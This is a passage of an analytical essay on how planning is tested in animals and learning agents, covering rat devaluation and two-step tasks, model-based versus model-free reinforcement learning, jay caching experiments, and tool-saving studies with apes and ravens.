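A failed test also doesn't show that an animal cannot plan. The same rat may pass after a few sessions and fail after many, even though it has learned more about the lever by then. By Dung's criterion, the rat is a minimal planner throughout, because it learned to press for what pressing leads to, but in the narrower sense it has stopped planning this action. Habits can also be a sensible way to save effort. Liljeholm points out that if all available actions lead to the same mixture of outcomes, working out their consequences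 gives an animal no extra control, and a reflexive or random choice may serve it better.

A second test leaves the food alone and changes what the action does. In contingency degradation, experimenters begin to deliver the same food when the animal has not acted. Liljeholm gives the usual measure of how much an action contributes:

ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

Suppose a rat has a 30% chance of getting a pellet in any ten seconds in which it presses a lever, and no chance otherwise, so the difference, ΔP, is 0.3. The experimenter then adds free pellets, so that the rat also has a 30% chance in any ten seconds in which it does not press. Pressing still produces pellets as often as before, but ΔP is 0 and the rat gains nothing by pressing. Liljeholm reports that ΔP reliably governs goal-directed choice in both humans and rodents.

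Contingency degradation is weaker evidence of a model than devaluation, because the animal experiences the new arrangement while it is still working. A model-free learner that stored separate values for pressing and waiting would also learn that waiting had become more rewarding, and would eventually press less. Devaluation avoids this problem because the outcome's value is changed away from the task. The two tests are still useful together, since devaluation changes an entry in the reward table and degradation changes what follows from the action. Liljeholm compares information about reward to a desire, and information about what follows from an action to a belief about means and ends. A standard philosophical account explains action by combining the two.

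Passing a devaluation test shows that an action depends on a represented outcome, but in all these experiments the reward comes soon after the action, and it may be only seconds away. The gate learner that opens the first of 229 gates will keep opening it after the food at the end becomes worthless. A rat that stops pressing for a pellet it now dislikes has represented the outcome of its action, which the gate learner has not done, although the rat's outcome is much nearer. On these performances alone, Dung's scale would still place the gate learner above the rat.

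### The two-step task

A devaluation test gives little data because each animal's behaviour is informative only for a short time, before the animal learns something new. Studying planning in the brain requires many planned choices from each animal. Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2017) therefore took a task that psychologists had developed for humans and adapted it for rats in *Dorsal hippocampus contributes to model-based planning*.

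The rat first pokes its nose into one of two choice ports. One leads to the left outcome port 80% of the time and the right outcome port 20% of the time, and the other has the reverse probabilities. The rat then has to go to whichever outcome port has opened, where it may get water. One outcome port gives water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap at unpredictable moments. To do well, the rat must track which outcome port is currently better and pick the choice port that usually leads there.

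The most revealing trials are those on which the rat gets water after an uncommon transition. Suppose that the left choice port usually leads to the left outcome port. The rat chooses left, arrives at the right outcome port by chance, and gets water. A simple model-free learner credits the choice that came before the water and becomes more likely to choose left again. A model-based agent raises its estimate of the right outcome port, which it can usually reach by choosing right, so it becomes more likely to switch. If it is certain that the right port now pays 80% of the time and the left port 20%, it can compute the chance of water for each choice:

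Left: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

Right: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

In *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, Miller reports on 19 rats in this task, which switched to the better choice port within several trials of a swap. Miller summarized their behaviour with a planning index, which rises when a rat repeats its choice after a common transition with water or an uncommon one without it, and when it switches in the other two cases. Every rat had a large positive score. The rats also tended to repeat earlier choices regardless of what happened. A mathematical model that combined planning with this tendency and two smaller biases described their choices well, and adding model-free learning did not improve the fit.

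Hasz and Redish, however, found in *Deliberation and procedural automation on a two-step task for rats* that a mixture of model-based and model-free methods better described their rats' behaviour. The balance between the two may depend on details of the task or on training. Monkeys and humans also show model-based behaviour in versions of the task, according to *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex*.

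A more serious doubt is whether behaviour that looks model-based on this task involves planning. Animals usually need extensive training to learn the task, and it has only a few arrangements. In Miller's version, either the left outcome port is better or the right one is. A rat could learn to recognize these two situations from recent rewards and acquire a habit for each, such as choosing left when the left outcome port is better. After getting water at the right outcome port by an uncommon transition, this rat would switch to the right choice port, as a planner would, but without considering where that port leads. Pereira and colleagues note that computer models with this strategy can closely resemble planners, and that their group had found direct evidence for it in mice.

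Pereira and colleagues tried to make such habits useless with a maze of 36 towers in a square grid, connected by removable walkways. On each trial, a light marked the randomly chosen tower where a mouse could get water. The shortest route often led away from the light at first, so a mouse that headed towards it would often choose the wrong direction. Across the main experiments, the mice made 59,651 journeys and had to choose a direction 282,855 times.

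The mice strongly favoured the shortest route. Eight mice worked through a series of layouts. On their first day with each of the last two, they chose correctly well above chance, even where heading for the light would have misled them. This analysis counted only a mouse's first visit to each tower on a trial, to exclude corrections made after a wrong turn. The mice are unlikely to have learned a separate habit for each situation, because there are more than a thousand combinations of start and goal and they performed well soon after a layout changed. They were using learned knowledge of how the maze fitted together. This does not show that they searched through possible routes before setting off, because an agent can store such knowledge in a form that makes search unnecessary.

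### Passing the tests without searching

The successor representation is one such form. An agent that uses it stores how often it can expect to reach each later state after taking an action, with visits further in the future counting for less. It stores the worth of each state separately. To find an action's value, it multiplies the expected visits to each state by what that state is worth and adds up the results:

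value of action = Σ (expected discounted visits to state x) × (worth of x)

The agent can learn these expectations by the same temporal-difference method that a Q-learner uses for rewards. After three trips through the gate, it would have stored 0.45 as the amount of food to expect after opening it. Multiplying this by the food's value of 10 gives 4.5, the same as in the Q-learner. If the food loses its value while the agent is away from the task, the agent multiplies 0.45 by 0 and takes the crumb, passing the devaluation test without looking ahead through any sequence of states.

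The limitation appears if the food keeps its worth but someone removes it and places the agent directly behind the gate, where it repeatedly finds nothing. The agent learns that there is no food there, but its stored figure for opening the gate remains 0.45 because it has not gone through the gate since the change. When returned to the start, it computes 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 and opens the gate. An agent that searches computes 0, because it combines two facts: the gate leads to that place, and the place has no food.

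| Value of opening the gate | Food becomes worthless elsewhere | Agent finds the food gone behind the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free learner | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Successor representation | 0 | 4.5 |
| Forward search | 0 | 0 |

The devaluation experiments with rats correspond to the first column, so they cannot distinguish the last two rows. They show that the animal represents the food as a result of its action, but the representation may link the two directly, without the steps between. To demonstrate forward search, an experimenter also has to change one of those steps away from the start and see whether the animal adjusts.

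Even this would not show that the animal searches at the moment of choice. An agent with a model can rehearse between trials, as in the Dyna architecture that Richard Sutton proposed around 1990. It simulates going through the gate and finding worthless food, then updates its stored values as if the trip had happened. For the gate learner, six simulated trips would lower the gate's value below the crumb's, just as six real ones would. When the agent returned to the task, it would only have to compare two stored numbers. This still counts as planning, although the evaluation happened before the moment of choice.

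Model-free training can also produce behaviour that looks model-based. In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind used model-free RL to train a recurrent network, in which activity carries over from one step to the next, on many episodes of the two-step task. They then fixed its connections, so that only its activity could change in response to new rewards. The trained network behaved like a model-based agent, tending to switch choices after a reward that followed an uncommon transition. Training favoured connections that produced this switching because it brought more reward over an episode. The network could have switched this way by inferring which outcome port was currently better, like the rat with two habits, so its choices alone do not show whether it also represented where each choice led.

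*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* describes a later network of the same family that plans explicitly. Its designers built in the ability to run rollouts, which are imagined sequences of actions that follow the network's own policy. Imagining a route is usually faster and less risky than travelling it, but it still uses time in which the agent could have acted. The network reproduced patterns in how people behaved in a navigation task that required planning several steps ahead.

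How a system was trained therefore doesn't show how it makes its choices. Model-free RL produced a network with model-based behaviour, and training on text produced the mechanism in Llama that resembles temporal-difference learning. A comment under the forum post makes the related point that AlphaZero without its search still seems fairly goal-directed, although the remaining network responds directly to the board position. Dung's proposal to assess planning by looking at a system's training can establish a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, but it cannot show whether the trained system represents the outcomes of its actions. Showing this requires a test in which those outcomes change, for machines as well as rats.

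## Food-storing experiments with jays

A rat in a devaluation experiment is hungry or thirsty when it presses the lever, so it already wants something like what the lever produces. People also prepare for needs they do not yet feel, as when they shop for food right after a large meal. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can anticipate a future event and act appropriately when it involves "satisfaction of a need not currently present" (Zentall, 2025, *Episodic memory in animals?*). If the hypothesis is right, anything other animals do to prepare for the future is either instinct or a response to a current appetite.

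Caching offers a way to test this, because a jay that hides a nut gives up the chance to eat it now and may not return for days or months. Caching alone proves little, since jays have an inherited urge to hide things and will hide stones if they have no suitable food. In *The control of food-caching behavior by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, de Kort, Correia and colleagues (2007) found that scrub jays with no choice of where to cache went on caching even when it was never rewarded. When the jays could choose between two places or two occasions, and only one brought a reward at recovery, they quickly learned to choose that one.

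The urge to cache therefore seems to be inherited, but jays can learn where to cache. This comes close to settling whether they plan in Dung's minimal sense. Putting a nut in a tray has no immediate benefit for a jay, yet the birds learned to prefer the tray that later yielded food, which shows a learned sensitivity to instrumental value. It takes a harder test to show that a jay chooses a hiding place by representing what tomorrow will be like.

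### What jays remember about their stores

A jay needs information from earlier days to plan for tomorrow. In 1998, the psychologists Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested what scrub jays remember about the food they store. The birds prefer wax worms to peanuts, and had learned that worms become unpalatable after a while but peanuts do not. The jays hid worms on one side of a tray and peanuts on the other. Zentall reports that they looked for the worms significantly more often, relative to the peanuts, when they got the tray back after 4 hours than after 124 hours (just over five days). The jays evidently remembered what they had hidden, where, and roughly how long ago.

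Clayton and Dickinson called this episodic-like memory, which means memory for what happened, where and when, with no claim that the bird consciously relives the event. Davies and Clayton (2024), in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, give two further requirements. The what, where and when must form a single representation, and the animal must be able to use it flexibly. They report that scrub jays meet both. The birds could tell apart two stores that differed only in when they were made, and could combine their memory of a store with something they learned later.

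Zentall is not convinced that this amounts to remembering an event. A person can know what the Declaration of Independence was, and where and when it was signed, without remembering the signing. A jay might similarly track whether each of its stores is still fresh. This objection matters less for planning than for memory, since an animal can predict tomorrow's breakfast from general knowledge as well as from memories of particular mornings. Researchers connect memory with planning mainly because of evidence from human patients. Davies and Clayton describe people with damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, who can neither recall their own past nor imagine their future.

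### A room without breakfast

Caroline Raby and colleagues at the University of Cambridge published the best-known test of planning in jays in 2007. The science writer Ed Yong (2008) describes the set-up in *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future*. Eight scrub jays lived in large cages, each with a middle room that opened onto a room at either end. Every evening, the jays got powdered pine nuts, which they could eat but not hide. They had no food overnight, and in the morning the researchers moved them to one of the end rooms for two hours. One end room always contained breakfast and the other never did. The jays could eat freely for the rest of the day.

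Each jay spent three mornings in each end room. On the sixth evening, the researchers gave the birds whole pine nuts and put trays of sand in both end rooms. This was the birds' only chance to cache in the experiment. On average, they cached about 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the room with it (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026, *Time in mind*). If jays had no preference, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty (t(7) = 3.01, p = 0.02). With only eight birds, the estimate of the effect's size is imprecise. Assuming that the test used the raw counts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 2 to 19 nuts.

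Raby realized that the jays might have favoured the room without breakfast because they associated it with hunger, not because they expected to be hungry there again. In a second experiment, the birds therefore got breakfast every morning, with peanuts in one end room and dog kibble in the other. When given both foods to cache in the evening, they preferred to put peanuts in the kibble room and kibble in the peanut room, according to Mongabay's *Birds plan for the future* (2007). Because the birds were fed in both rooms, an association with hunger cannot explain this preference.

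Both results are hard to explain by model-free learning because the jays had only one opportunity to cache, so none had yet cached a nut in either room and come back for it. A planner could do without that experience by combining three facts: one room has no breakfast, a hidden nut stays where it is, and the bird may be in that room the next morning.

It is less clear that the jays acted for a need they did not feel at the time. Both experiments varied what the birds could expect in the morning, but neither made their evening appetite conflict with their appetite the next day. A jay that still had some appetite in the evening would already have wanted pine nuts, and under the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis an animal can act on a current desire.

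### Hiding food the bird does not want now

Two further studies used specific satiety to separate present from future desire. An animal that has just eaten a lot of one food temporarily loses interest in it but still wants others. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* (Thom and Clayton, 2014) describes how Correia and colleagues applied this to scrub jays in 2007. For example, a jay eats its fill of kibble and then gets the chance to hide both kibble and peanuts, at a time when it would rather have peanuts. Before returning its stores, the researchers feed it peanuts, so by then it would rather have kibble. To have the food it will want later, the jay must hide kibble when it has just had enough of it.

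On the first trial, the jays followed their present appetite and hid less of the food they had just eaten. On the second and third trials, they switched to hiding the food they would want when they recovered it. Lucy Cheke and Clayton reported in 2012 that Eurasian jays, a related species, can also overcome their current desires to provide for two different future needs.

A planner and a simple learner would both do badly on the first trial, because neither has had any sign yet that a meal of peanuts will come before recovery. Only the later trials are informative, but by then the birds have been through a recovery session in which they had a store of peanuts just after eating peanuts, and they may have learned from the disappointment. The jays in Raby's experiments could not have learned in this way.

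The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis dispute even the description of what Correia's birds did. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* reports their objection that the jays did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable, and so did not anticipate a future desire for it. Davies and Clayton, by contrast, call the work on both species "clear evidence against" the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

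### Two explanations without foresight

Critics have proposed two other explanations for these results. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, call them the Mnemonic Association Hypothesis and the Compensatory Caching Hypothesis.

According to the mnemonic association hypothesis, the jay learns when it recovers its food. It finds kibble when it wants kibble, remembers hiding it there, and forms a positive association with that act of caching, so it does the same next time. The bird needs a good memory, because hours of eating, sleeping and flying about separate caching from recovery, but it does not need to anticipate what it will want in the future. This resembles Monte Carlo control in RL, which also credits an action with the reward that followed, however much happened in between.

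Mnemonic association can explain the satiety experiments, in which the birds changed their behaviour only after a recovery session. It can also explain why de Kort's jays came to prefer the rewarded tray, and why scrub jays in another experiment stopped hiding a food that had always gone bad by the time they recovered it. It cannot explain Raby's results, because her birds cached only once and had no earlier recovery in the experiment to learn from.

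Compensatory caching does explain Raby's results. The comparative psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested that jays may simply tend to put a food where they have not been finding that food. Amodio and colleagues describe a mechanism that would do this. For each kind of food, the bird gives every place a weight, and it caches more in places with higher weights. At first, three places A, B and C have equal weights. If the bird then finds peanuts in A, the weight for A falls:

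w(A) < w(B) = w(C)

The bird now hides its peanuts mostly in B and C. It can follow this rule without representing tomorrow. In Raby's first experiment, a bird following the rule would store pine nuts in the room without breakfast. In her second, it would store peanuts in the kibble room and kibble in the peanut room.

Such a rule could well have evolved, because a jay that spreads each kind of food widely still has some of every kind left if thieves raid one place. Amodio and colleagues also mention wild American crows that fed at walnut trees and never hid the nuts close by, carrying them up to two kilometres away. This fits the rule, though crows could also have other reasons to take nuts away from a tree where others are feeding.

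Neither alternative explains all the published results, but the two together do, and a jay could use both. The planning hypothesis has the advantage of being one explanation rather than two. That advantage is small, because animals often have several mechanisms for the same job and each of these two is simpler than planning. The argument so far has relied on verbal descriptions of the mechanisms, which are easy to adjust to fit the results. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* replaces these descriptions with a computer model that covers 28 published experiments.

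The two alternatives have different consequences for Dung's claim about jays. A bird that learns by mnemonic association still plans minimally, because it is sensitive to what its caching leads to. If it instead follows the compensatory rule, it has learned where food tends to be but nothing about the effects of hiding food there. It would have learned the same thing if every nut it hid had disappeared. If compensatory caching explains Raby's results, the most famous evidence for planning in jays does not show even minimal planning.

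### Setting planning against compensation

In Raby's design, a planner and a compensator should hide food in the same room. Amodio and colleagues, including Raby's former collaborator Clayton, looked for a design in which the two should hide it in different rooms. They enrolled nine Eurasian jays and tested six in each of two experiments, mostly the same birds. The others dropped out for reasons such as refusing the food or becoming agitated.

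The second experiment is the simpler one, and the researchers preregistered it, which means that they published their plan before the test began. On nine consecutive mornings, each jay spent 15 minutes with access to one of three rooms, which it visited in rotation. The bowl there contained powdered nuts on one day and nothing on the next. For three of the six birds, the schedule looked like this:

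| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–3 | food | empty | food |
| Days 4–6 | empty | food | empty |
| Days 7–9 | food | empty | food |
| Days 10–12, if the pattern continued | empty | food | empty |

About three hours after the ninth visit, each bird got 50 whole nuts or nut halves and could cache in all three rooms. A compensator should have preferred room 2, where it had found food only once, whereas a planner should have avoided room 2 because that was the only room where it could expect food over the next three days. A planner should have cached in room 1 if it was providing only for the following day, or in rooms 1 and 3 if it was looking further ahead. The other three birds had the opposite schedule, with food on the days when these birds had none, which reversed the predictions.

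Most of the birds with the schedule in the table hid almost the same number of nuts in each room. One jay, Caracas, hid 8 in room 1, 7 in room 2 and 7 in room 3, and another, Quito, hid 9, 8 and 8. Among the birds with the opposite schedule, Rome hid 6, 3 and 7, as a compensator would. Two others showed a similar tendency, but one of them hid only two nuts.

The researchers compared nine statistical models of how the birds might have distributed their nuts. An even spread had a probability of 0.72, compensatory caching 0.16 and planning 0.002. By these figures, an even spread is only 4.5 times as probable as compensatory caching, which is weak evidence against compensation, and compensatory caching is about 80 times as probable as planning.

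In the first experiment, the rooms had alternated between powdered peanuts and powdered macadamia nuts, and the birds could cache both foods at the end. In the best model, which had a probability of 0.997, each bird had its own taste in nuts and the room made no difference. Caracas, for example, hid 28 peanuts and no macadamias. One jay, Lisbon, cached as a planner would, and planning scored higher than compensation only because of this bird. The data are also sparse, since of the six birds, Quito hid nothing and another hid a single nut.

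Amodio and colleagues conclude that these experiments support neither hypothesis. They caution that each bird had only one test, so the experiments can exclude only very large effects. Raby's jays spent two hours in a room each morning instead of 15 minutes, and a room that had breakfast once always had it. In the wild, Eurasian jays mainly store tree nuts such as acorns, and they probably seldom find places where such food comes and goes every few days.

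The design also tests a demanding kind of planning. To expect an empty bowl in room 1 on day 10, a jay has to combine a three-day rotation of rooms with a two-day alternation of food. A jay could plan with a cruder forecast, for example by assuming that each room will have food about as often as before. It would then expect to lack food in room 2 and cache there, as a compensator would. A clear result in favor of compensatory caching would therefore not have ruled out every form of planning. Raby's experiments used fixed rooms, which made the forecast easy, but they could not distinguish a planner from a compensator.

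### The opposite result in Canada jays

Martin, Martin and colleagues (2021) used Raby's procedure with Canada jays in *No evidence for future planning in Canada jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*. Over four weeks, they ran the test comparing breakfast with no breakfast three times and the test comparing two different breakfasts once. The Canada jays did the opposite of Raby's scrub jays and stored food where it was usually available.

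This finding is evidence against both leading explanations of Raby's results, at least if they are meant to apply to jays in general. A planner and a compensator should both favour the room without breakfast, but the Canada jays behaved more like birds that hide food where they are used to finding it. Martin and colleagues suggest that researchers reconsider "complex cognition" as an explanation of caching in jays.

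Canada jays live in northern forests year-round and depend on stored food to survive the winter and feed their young. In his doctoral thesis, *Food Caching Decisions in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, Martin found that captive birds preferred to hide food in conifers, which help to preserve it. They also changed how they defended their stores according to the risk of theft, and adjusted the mix of nutrients they stored. They failed only when they had to prepare for a food shortage in the near future. A bird can evidently manage its stores very well without passing Raby's test, so skilful caching in the wild is not in itself evidence of planning.

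The failure could reflect a real difference between species. Canada jays store food in autumn for the winter and may have little use for predicting the next day's breakfast, whereas scrub jays cache all year round and hide perishable food as well as nuts. Davies and Clayton also allow that planning ability may vary within the crow family. But Raby's result could equally be a product of chance or of some detail of her procedure. Deciding between these possibilities would require repeating Raby's experiments with scrub jays, as Amodio and colleagues had already urged because their own results with Eurasian jays differed from hers.

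### No preference for getting food back sooner

If scrub jays foresee recovering their food, they should care when they will recover it. Insects go bad, and the longer a store stays in the ground, the more time thieves have to find it. Thom and Clayton therefore expected the birds to prefer earlier recovery. In their first experiment, they gave eight scrub jays 40 worms to hide in three trays. They returned one tray after 1 hour, another after 25 hours and the last after 49 hours. Each bird completed eight trials, and each of its trays always had the same delay. Lego blocks in different arrangements helped the birds recognize the trays.

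Over the last three trials, the number of worms the jays hid did not differ significantly between the 1-hour and 49-hour trays (p = 0.904), and their choices did not shift noticeably with experience. In a second experiment, the birds had a single tray and 20 worms. They hid an average of 5.24 worms when the tray came back after 7 minutes and 4.97 when it came back after 26 hours.

A reward-maximizing agent that discounted later food would have filled the 1-hour tray first. With γ at 0.99 per hour, for example, a worm counts for 99% of its full value after 1 hour and 61% after 49 hours. The jays' indifference could mean that they are very patient, which would give them a high score on Dung's scale, but it could also mean that they do not represent the delay at all. Thom and Clayton mention that the birds may never have learned when each tray came back. They also point out that a jay could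 choose between eating and caching through simple competition between two urges, without representing how long the food will be away.

Jays may be able to represent delays despite this result. Scrub jays in the 1998 memory experiment responded to how long ago they had hidden their worms, and a failure to find a preference can always be explained in several ways.

### Few birds and a specialised behaviour

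Raby used eight jays and Amodio used six in each test, so individual birds could change the result. One bird, Lisbon, reversed the order of planning and compensation in Amodio's first experiment. The studies are not entirely independent, because Clayton co-authored all the scrub jay experiments described above and those that tested planning in Eurasian jays. She has also published results, including Amodio's and Thom's, that count against her earlier conclusions. Still, the field has had trouble replicating findings on other topics too. *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory through the incidental encoding* acknowledges that later work did not reproduce some earlier findings on how these birds protect their stores.

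Testing more birds would make the counts more reliable but would not remove a difficulty with caching itself. Although caching makes jays convenient to study, natural selection has shaped it for a very long time, so jays may have inherited good rules about where to hide food. An experimenter who sees a jay put food in the right place has to exclude each of these rules separately, and Shettleworth's suggestion shows how easily a plausible one can be overlooked. The best evidence for learning is that jays come to prefer the more rewarding hiding place, which requires no foresight. Raby's results remain the best caching evidence for foresight in scrub jays, but an unlearned rule explains them equally well.

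Even if jays do plan their food stores, they might be unable to plan anything else. Davies and Clayton raise this problem for episodic-like memory, since much of the evidence in birds comes from species that specialize in storing food. Black-capped chickadees, which also store food, remembered when events had happened in a food-storing task but not in a less natural one. Humans can plan for almost any goal. If planning is a sign of general intelligence, as Dung expects, it matters whether jays can plan beyond the food storing they evolved to do. An inherited rule about hiding nuts would not help a jay decide whether to keep a tool.

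## Tool-saving experiments with ravens, crows and apes

In 2005, the psychologist Endel Tulving proposed a test based on keeping a tool for later. He held that only humans can mentally time travel, or imagine themselves in a past or future event, and he expected animal researchers to disagree. The test came from an Estonian children's story in which a girl dreams of a birthday party where the guests eat chocolate pudding, but she can't have any because everyone has to bring a spoon and she has none. The next evening she goes to bed with a spoon in her hand. *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* (Scarf, Smith and Stuart, 2014) reports that Tulving would have given up his claim if an animal had passed a comparable test.

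In the laboratory version, an animal first learns to use a particular tool to get food from an apparatus. Later it can choose from several objects, most of them useless for the task. After a further delay it gets access to the apparatus, and it passes if it has chosen the tool, kept it and brought it along. *Great apes can defer exchange* (Osvath and Persson, 2013) reports that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler suggested a similar arrangement with two rooms in the 1920s. Köhler had watched chimpanzees prepare for things they could see, and thought preparing for something out of sight would be a greater achievement.

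### What a spoon test has to exclude

An animal could pick the right tool without considering the future. It might learn over repeated trials that taking the tool leads to a reward, or the sight of the apparatus might prompt it to take the tool. The tool might also be attractive in itself through conditioned reinforcement, because it has brought food before and the other objects have not. In a strict test, experimenters therefore examine the first trial of a new problem, hide the apparatus during the choice, and offer alternatives that past rewards have made just as attractive as the right tool.

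*Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* adds that the animal should not already want the reward when it chooses, which is what the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is about. The tool-saving experiments do not test that hypothesis because they do not set a present appetite against a later one.

Researchers disagree about whether an experiment must use only a single trial. Suddendorf and Corballis insist on it, because later trials give the animal a chance to learn. Scarf and colleagues consider this unrealistic for apes, since nobody can tell an ape what is about to happen. Studies of children use one trial, but the experimenter can tell the child that she is going back to the room with the locked box.

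Work with children also shows why the tool's history matters. Suddendorf and colleagues showed children a locked box and, 15 minutes later in another room, let them take one of four keys back to it. Among four-year-olds, 65% chose the right key, compared with 29% of three-year-olds. In 2018, another group gave children two objects that were both valuable to them, but only one could solve the problem they had seen. Children under five chose at chance even though they remembered the problem, as Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) report in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*. A four-year-old who passes an ordinary spoon test may therefore just be taking the object that has worked before.

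### Apes that saved tools and apes that did not

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call ran the first spoon test with apes, in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). They trained five bonobos and five orangutans to get a fruit treat out of an apparatus, according to Scientific American. They then blocked the apparatus and gave each ape five minutes with two suitable and six unsuitable tools. The ape then had to leave the room for an hour. When it returned, it could use the apparatus if it had taken a suitable tool with it and brought it back.

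Scarf and colleagues list results for three bonobos and three orangutans, which each had 16 trials and succeeded on between 13% and 94% of them. Three of the six succeeded on the first trial. An orangutan called Dokana failed only once. A bonobo called Kuno failed the first six trials and succeeded on the last four, which looks more like learning from results than planning.

The apes could see the apparatus when they chose a tool, but in a later experiment they succeeded without seeing it. Another experiment extended the delay to 14 hours. The suitable tools had brought food in training and the unsuitable ones had not, so the apes might have just liked them better. But the apes did not carry the tool when there was no task to use it for, even though the experimenters rewarded them for carrying it. The study met the condition about cues in one experiment and partly dealt with the tool's history,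 but most of its data come from repeated trials.

Mathias and Helena Osvath of Lund University published a second study in 2008, described in Live Science's *Like Humans, Other Apes Plan Ahead*. They tested two female chimpanzees and a male orangutan, and the tool was a plastic hose for sucking up fruit soup. Each ape chose one of four items in a room from which it could not see the apparatus, and got access to the soup 70 minutes later. Each ape had 14 trials, and their success rates were 79%, 79% and 86%. Both chimpanzees succeeded on the first trial, but the orangutan did not.

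When the Osvaths put a grape among the items, the apes did about as well as before, giving up the grape for the soup. This shows self-control, but an ape might also prefer the hose to a grape because the hose had become very attractive. According to Osvath and Persson, the study controlled for this possibility. Scientific American's *Nevermore, or Tomorrow?* describes how such a control works with apes. The experimenter offers a second tool, which should be as attractive as the first but brings no extra benefit. An ape that chose tools only for their past rewards would take it. The Osvaths' study kept the apparatus out of sight and addressed the tool's history, but it tested only three animals.

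The results look less impressive next to those of Dufour and Sterck, who tested ten chimpanzees in *Chimpanzees fail to plan in an exchange task* (2008). The chimpanzees had learned to use a hook to reach a bottle of juice and had to save one for an hour. Seven never succeeded in 17 trials. The other three succeeded five, five and seven times, but none did so on the first trial. Dufour and Sterck concluded that these three had planned. Scarf and colleagues, who corrected for the number of animals tested, found that only one of them performed above chance. Across the three ape studies, they found that seven of 19 animals did.

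Dufour and Sterck's chimpanzees all failed a related task in which they had to save a token and exchange it with a human for food. In training, they had received plenty of food for immediately exchanging this token. Osvath and Persson repeated the task with two chimpanzees and two orangutans, using a strip of metal as the token, a piece of banana as the reward and a delay of 15 minutes. In the version where an ape could take only one object, the chimpanzee Manda chose and exchanged the strip on 9 of 13 trials and the orangutan Naong on 11 of 13. The other orangutan, Dunja, chose it on 11 of 14 trials but never exchanged it. Each time she went back to the male, who took it from her. Bourjade, Call and colleagues also found that chimpanzees failed an exchange task that bonobos and orangutans passed, in *Bonobos and orangutans, but not chimpanzees, flexibly plan for the future*.

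Monkeys have done worse. In a 2012 study of tool saving, six long-tailed macaques each had 17 trials with a delay of only five minutes, and none ever succeeded. Osvath and Persson also report that capuchins and Tonkean macaques failed to save tokens.

Scarf and colleagues use the monkeys' failures to argue that the apes did not pass by association alone. They reason that monkeys learn associations well, so they should have passed too if association were enough. Osvath and Persson make a similar argument about Dufour and Sterck's chimpanzees, which left behind a token that had earned them food many times. Both cases show that a history of reward does not guarantee success. They are weaker evidence that the successful apes planned, because a monkey might fail for some other reason, such as dropping whatever it cannot use immediately. Scarf and colleagues acknowledge that something in the set-up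 may have caused the monkeys' failure.

### Ravens with stones and tokens

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) ran the best-known test in birds, reported in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*. They chose tasks for which ravens have no inherited habit. Ravens seldom use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. Five hand-raised adults took part, four in each task.

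For the tool task, the ravens learned in five trials to open a box of food with a stone, and then found that other objects did not open it. The next day they saw the box with food inside but had no stone, and watched the experimenters take the box away. An hour later, in a different place, they could take one of four objects from a tray, and the experimenters brought the box back 15 minutes later. For the exchange task, the ravens first traded a token for food in 35 trials. An experimenter who had never bartered with them then offered the tray three times in a row on each trial, and the bartering experimenter appeared elsewhere 15 minutes later.

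Further experiments extended the delay to 17 hours or added a piece of food to the tray, which the raven could eat at once instead of taking the tool or token. In the last experiment, the raven could use the object soon after choosing it. The table counts the times the ravens chose the right object and later used it.

| | Stone | Token |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | 43 of 56 | 111 of 144 |
| 17-hour delay | 16 of 18 | 23 of 24 |
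| Food on the tray, 15-minute delay | 30 of 42 | 37 of 56 |
| Food on the tray, short delay | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

Only three ravens continued with the stone after the first experiment, because a fourth had discovered how to open the box without it. When the tray held food but neither the stone nor the token, the ravens always took the food.

The first trials are the most informative, because the ravens had never saved these objects before and so cannot have learned from earlier trials that saving them would bring a reward. In the eight first trials across both tasks, the ravens chose the right object every time and used it in six. Random choices among four objects would all be right about once in 65,000 attempts. The box was also out of sight. But the objects were not equally attractive, because the stone and the token had brought food and the others never had.

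### The dispute over the ravens

Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Suddendorf made this objection soon after the study appeared. Redshaw and Taylor told Scientific American that the ravens could simply have learned to associate the tool with good food. Such a raven takes the stone because it likes it. When the box appears fifteen minutes later, the raven still has the stone and does what it learned to do in training. It never has to connect the choice with the later use. Osvath and Persson had admitted that their own apes' choosing and exchanging might also have been "cognitively separated". Robert Hampton, a psychologist at Emory University, agreed with the critics, and in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids* (2019) he denies that the experiments demonstrate planning at all.

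The objection also applies to the trials with food on the tray. A raven with a high stored value for the stone could give up a small treat for it, just as the gate learner gives up the crumb. Simulations of simple learners can test whether such stored values are enough to reproduce the ape and raven results.

Kabadayi and Osvath had tried to rule out this explanation with their last experiment. They reasoned that if the ravens valued the stone only for itself, they should choose it equally often whatever the delay. With food on the tray, the ravens always chose the stone or token when the wait was short, but when they had to wait 15 minutes they chose the stone on 74% of trials and the token on 73%. Kabadayi and Osvath conclude that the birds valued the objects for their relation to a future event.

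The difference is clear, but the experiments differed in more than the delay. In the last one, the ravens had had more practice, and they walked past the box or the bartering experimenter on their way to the tray. They could not see either while choosing, but a fresh reminder of the food might have made the stone or token more attractive. An experiment that changed only the delay would give better evidence that ravens take time into account.

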